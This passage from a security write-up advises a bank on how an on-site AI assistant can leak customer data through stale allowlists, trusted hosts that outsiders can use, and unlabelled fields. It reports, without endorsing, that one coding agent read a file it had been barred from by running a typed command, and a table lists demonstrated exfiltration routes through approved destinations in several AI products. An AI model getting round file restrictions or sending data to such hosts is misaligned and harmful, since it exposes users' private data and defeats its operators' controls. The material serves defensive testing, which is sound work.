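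The scripts were used on 482 sites, but not all of those sites necessarily leaked private data, and the scripts may have improved in the years since. A chatbot's deny selectors can fail in the same way as the scripts' rules, because both decide what to copy by looking at labels that a developer may have omitted. The Walgreens case is especially relevant because it involved a large company that had made a serious effort.

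Nobody appears to have published a comparable audit of the deny selectors in AI assistants on live sites. The closest recent evidence comes from assistants that read other companies' pages, such as the one that collected a social security number from a US tax form. That case shows that typed data still leaves the browser, but it doesn't show how often a site's own masking rules fail.

### Stale lists, trusted hosts and unlabelled fields

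Salesforce's expired domain and a renamed CSS class cause the same kind of failure. The rule was correct when someone wrote it, but the domain or class it refers to has since changed, and the software keeps applying the rule without an error. A test at launch can't detect this. The bank would have to repeat its tests whenever the page changes, and check its permitted domains even when the page hasn't changed, because a domain's registration may change separately.

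The Microsoft cases were different, because the permitted hosts still belonged to Microsoft. The trouble was that outsiders could use them. Willison has collected several more examples, here with the dates of his posts:

| Product | What the product permitted | How an outsider could obtain the data |
|---|---|---|
| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | Visits to a site for inspecting web requests | Anyone can create a page there that records its visitors' requests |
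| Superhuman, January 2026 | Images from Google's documents host | A form on that host stores data contained in the request |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Connections to Anthropic's own API | An attacker's account there can receive uploaded files |
| Microsoft Copilot Cowork, May 2026 | Emails to the user's own inbox without approval | The message can load images from outside when the user opens it |

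In the last example, Microsoft exempted sending a message to oneself from approval because it looks harmless, but displaying the message caused requests to other servers. The maker of the email program Superhuman issued a fix. All four examples are researchers' demonstrations, so they add to the evidence that permitted destinations can be unsafe, but they don't show how often criminals use such destinations.

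Before listing a host, the bank should ask whether an outsider can open an account there, read what visitors send, or get the host to forward a request. Its own help site might fail this test because of the redirect at `/help/leave`, and a customer forum under `/help` would let outsiders write text for the assistant to read.

Unlabelled fields are harder to find, because a list of rules doesn't show which ones its author forgot. Antigravity had a related weakness. It refused to open files that the developer had marked as off limits, but the model found a way to read one of them through a typed command, because the tool that ran the command didn't check the file's label, which was correct.

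The bank can look for both problems with a variation on Roesner and Kohlbrenner's sentences about Alice. It can fill every field of a test account with a different invented value, including the merchant notes, the frames and the tool results, then search for those values in everything that leaves the browser and the bank's server. A value that turns up where it shouldn't shows which field the rules missed. The search should also cover encoded copies and screenshots, and the bank should add a value for each new field.
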